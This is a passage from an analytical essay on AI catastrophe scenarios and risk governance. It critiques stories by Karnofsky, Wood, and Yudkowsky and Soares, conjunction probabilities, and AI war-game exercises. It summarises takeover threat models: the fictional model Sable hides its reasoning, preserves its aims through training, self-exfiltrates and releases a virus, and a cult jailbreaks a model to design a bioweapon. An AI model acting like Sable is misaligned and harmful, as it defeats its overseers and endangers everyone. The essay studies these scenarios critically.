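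The colleague is right about the chart. Suppose a company caught 100 incidents last year and 10 this year. Its models may have misbehaved 200 times last year and 20 times this year, with staff catching half of the cases both times. Or they may have misbehaved 200 times each year, with staff catching half of the cases last year but only one in twenty this year. The chart would look the same either way, so the company needs another way to estimate how much it misses, such as planting known misbehaviour and counting how often its monitors detect it.

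Karnofsky's story shows well how past success creates false assurance and how the burden of proof gets reversed, but it leaves out authority. The colleague can argue but can't stop anything, and no board, auditor or regulator ever has to decide whether to proceed. The most important step is the spread of these models into banks, governments and armies, and Karnofsky covers it by writing that similar debates happened in many places and people mostly pressed on. But in 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model and Anthropic delayed a training run. Those sacrifices were modest, but readers can't learn why some requests for restraint succeed from a story in which all of them fail.

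Karnofsky wrote the story to be easy to picture and considers it "very unlikely" that the details will match the future. He also says his argument for expecting AI to have dangerous goals is far from watertight.

### Ignored warnings and a weak coalition

Governments do appear in *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), a history of humanity's end told by a surviving AI in 2036. David Wood, a British futurist, lists seven warnings that people ignore. Most are real, including the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the WannaCry computer worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017. In the last two, which are invented, a cult breaks through an AI model's safeguards in 2028 and uses the model to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people, and another cult almost starts a nuclear war a year later.

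Wood is strongest on how an agreement can fail after it is signed. A coalition of safety advocates wins pledges that independent bodies will audit new models, that developers will work on remote shutdown switches and that AI will never have sole control of dangerous weapons. Many politicians sign without meaning it, and nobody punishes violations. The most secretive developers, who have far more money than the coalition, never join. When they hear that the second cult has obtained an early version of a superintelligent AI, they drop what caution they had in order to finish first. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team takes more risk when it thinks a hated rival is close.

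But Wood's story leaves out the decisions that lead to most of the deaths. Nuclear weapons launch because they turn out to be "tied into buggy AI systems in more ways than any humans had appreciated". Somebody must have approved those connections, one contract at a time, and a reader who wanted to prevent the disaster would need to know who and why. Wood instead blames overconfidence, bad philosophy and a group of "accelerationists" who deliberately confuse the public. Misleading campaigns do happen, but most real disasters have had more complicated causes than a plot by one faction.

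Wood's retelling of the 737 MAX crashes has the same weakness. In his version, safety engineers warn of a danger, Boeing overrules them to protect its share price, and the FAA knowingly ignores the danger. That suggests braver officials are the remedy, but most FAA engineers knew too little about the software to object to it.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute include a story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for a night to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read, and during the run it works out how to keep its aims through later training. After Galvanic deploys it to customers, Sable copies itself outside the company, gathers money and human helpers, and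 eventually releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People then give AI more computing power in the hope of a cure. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

Galvanic's clearest failure is starting an experiment that its staff can't follow. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it left hacking agents running without a monitor. Galvanic also relies on training to remove bad behaviour, as the companies in Karnofsky's story do.

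The story follows the model's plans far more closely than the company's. Readers learn little about who approved the overnight run or whether anyone could have refused. This is deliberate, because Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no company could manage such a model safely with today's methods, and that a more careful Galvanic would have failed too. If they are right, better management can help only by preventing anyone from building the model. But the managers hardly appear in the story, so it can't be evidence that good managers would have failed.

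Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they invented the details. They claim to know only the ending, just as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will decide the game. The comparison assumes that the AI is vastly stronger than us and is working against us. They have to establish both points in the rest of the book, because Sable's success in the story is not evidence for either.

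### Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence

Yudkowsky himself had explained why in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that people often begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if somebody had observed those events. A screenwriter picks events because they make a good film, so we can't learn from them how often such things happen. Yet viewers remember them almost as they remember real cases. Even someone who argues that AI will not be like *The Terminator* is still using the film as a starting point.

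Careful scenarios, like films, need a coherent chain of events that keeps people interested, which favours visible villains, dramatic meetings and a clear last chance to stop. Many of the failures at NASA and OpenAI were much duller. For example, a chart lost its line about temperature, and one team did not tell another about a message board.

### The conjunction problem

A second difficulty is that each event a writer adds makes the whole story less likely, because one more thing has to happen, but often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second group gave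 the higher estimate, although a break in relations is at least as likely as an invasion and a break together. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

Suppose that a story of an AI catastrophe has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$,

or about 11%. A reader who nods at every step may come away thinking that the ending is about 80% likely.

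The usual reply is that the story is only one way to reach the ending. If Sable had not released a virus, it might have found something else. Suppose that there are ten separate routes to catastrophe, that each has only a 5% chance of happening, and that they are independent. The chance of at least one is

$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.401$,

or about 40%. So someone can consistently think that every particular story is very unlikely and that a catastrophe of some kind is quite likely.

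Both calculations are correct, but their inputs are guesses, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the 80% or the 5%. Small changes to these inputs greatly change the results. At 90% per step instead of 80%, the story's chance rises from 11% to 35%, and at 2% per route instead of 5%, the chance of some catastrophe falls from 40% to 18%. The number of steps is also a choice. Dividing the same events into five steps, still at 80% each, gives the story a 33% chance.

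The assumption that the routes are independent is at least as doubtful. They share causes, such as a race between companies or a regulator with too few experts, so a government that fixed one cause might make several routes less likely at once. Each row of the table gives every route a 5% chance and changes only how the routes are related.

| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one |
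|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% |
| They are independent | 40% |
| All need a general failure of management, which has a 10% chance and gives each route a 50% chance | 10% |
| They always happen together | 5% |

The third row is an invented extreme, but it fits the NASA, Boeing and OpenAI cases better than independence does, because the same few management failures kept recurring. Under its assumption, something is less likely to go wrong, but if management did fail, about five routes would open on average. One accident can also make the next less likely, as may have happened when OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in.

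The ten-step story has a similar problem. If 80% is each step's chance considered alone, rather than its chance given the earlier steps, the chance of the whole story could be anything from zero to 80%. Rushed testing and weak monitoring tend to occur in the same company, so multiplying a separate guess for each can make a disaster look less likely than it is.

Neither sum gives a usable estimate of the risk. They are useful mainly for checking arguments that disaster is nearly certain because one story is convincing, or impossible because one step in it is weak. Forecasts with dates are easier to test. *AI 2027* has graded its early predictions, but accuracy on revenue or benchmarks is weak evidence that it is right about how a committee would vote in a crisis.

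### What players do in Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises partly address the complaint that a writer decides everything, because the players make decisions without knowing how the game will end. The best documented one about AI is Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers including Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher. Teams play AI companies and governments, mainly American and Chinese. In each round they decide what research to pursue and what to do about their rivals, openly or in secret. Facilitators work out the consequences, partly with dice, and move the game forward in time until someone builds AI powerful enough to transform the world or a disaster ends the game.

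In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues describe what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams made the game world less stable. Players in company roles often had aims that conflicted with their governments' aims. Teams negotiated international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Computer security mattered a great deal because teams could steal what they had failed to develop. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The better endings generally required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

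These results fit the race model and much of *AI 2027*, but they are not fully independent of either. People who already worried about races designed the game and decided how dangerous a hasty project would be. If the rules make racing risky, players who race will have accidents. The players' decision to race is more informative, because many had come to an event about the dangers of AI and still found it hard to hold back once another team might win. The evidence would be stronger if it came from recorded moves instead of facilitators' impressions, and if the organisers had changed one rule at a time, for instance by letting teams inspect one another in half of the games to see whether agreements lasted longer.

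Players may act more recklessly or more cautiously than real leaders would. They may take more risks because they lose nothing if the game ends in catastrophe. They may also find it easier to be cautious because they don't face shareholders, elections or colleagues threatening to leave. Exercises are poorly suited to studying normalization of deviance, because the incubation periods Turner described last for years, while a game lasts only hours and doesn't give players time to get used to deviations.

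Exercises are better suited to sudden crises. In 2025 RAND published results from an exercise called *Infinite Potential*, in which players acted as senior US officials during a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their choices depended heavily on whether they thought a foreign state, terrorists or an AI acting on its own was responsible, and they lacked good ways to find out. Such an exercise can reveal that a government has no plan for a crisis, though not how likely the crisis is. Reagan's question similarly revealed a weakness that Ware had known about for years.

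An exercise avoids the doubt about stand-ins when its players are the people who would make the real decisions. OpenAI could test its 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts by sending its on-call staff a realistic alert on a holiday weekend, without telling them it is a drill, and timing how long they take to stop the run. It could repeat the drill in the week before a major release, when stopping would be most disruptive.
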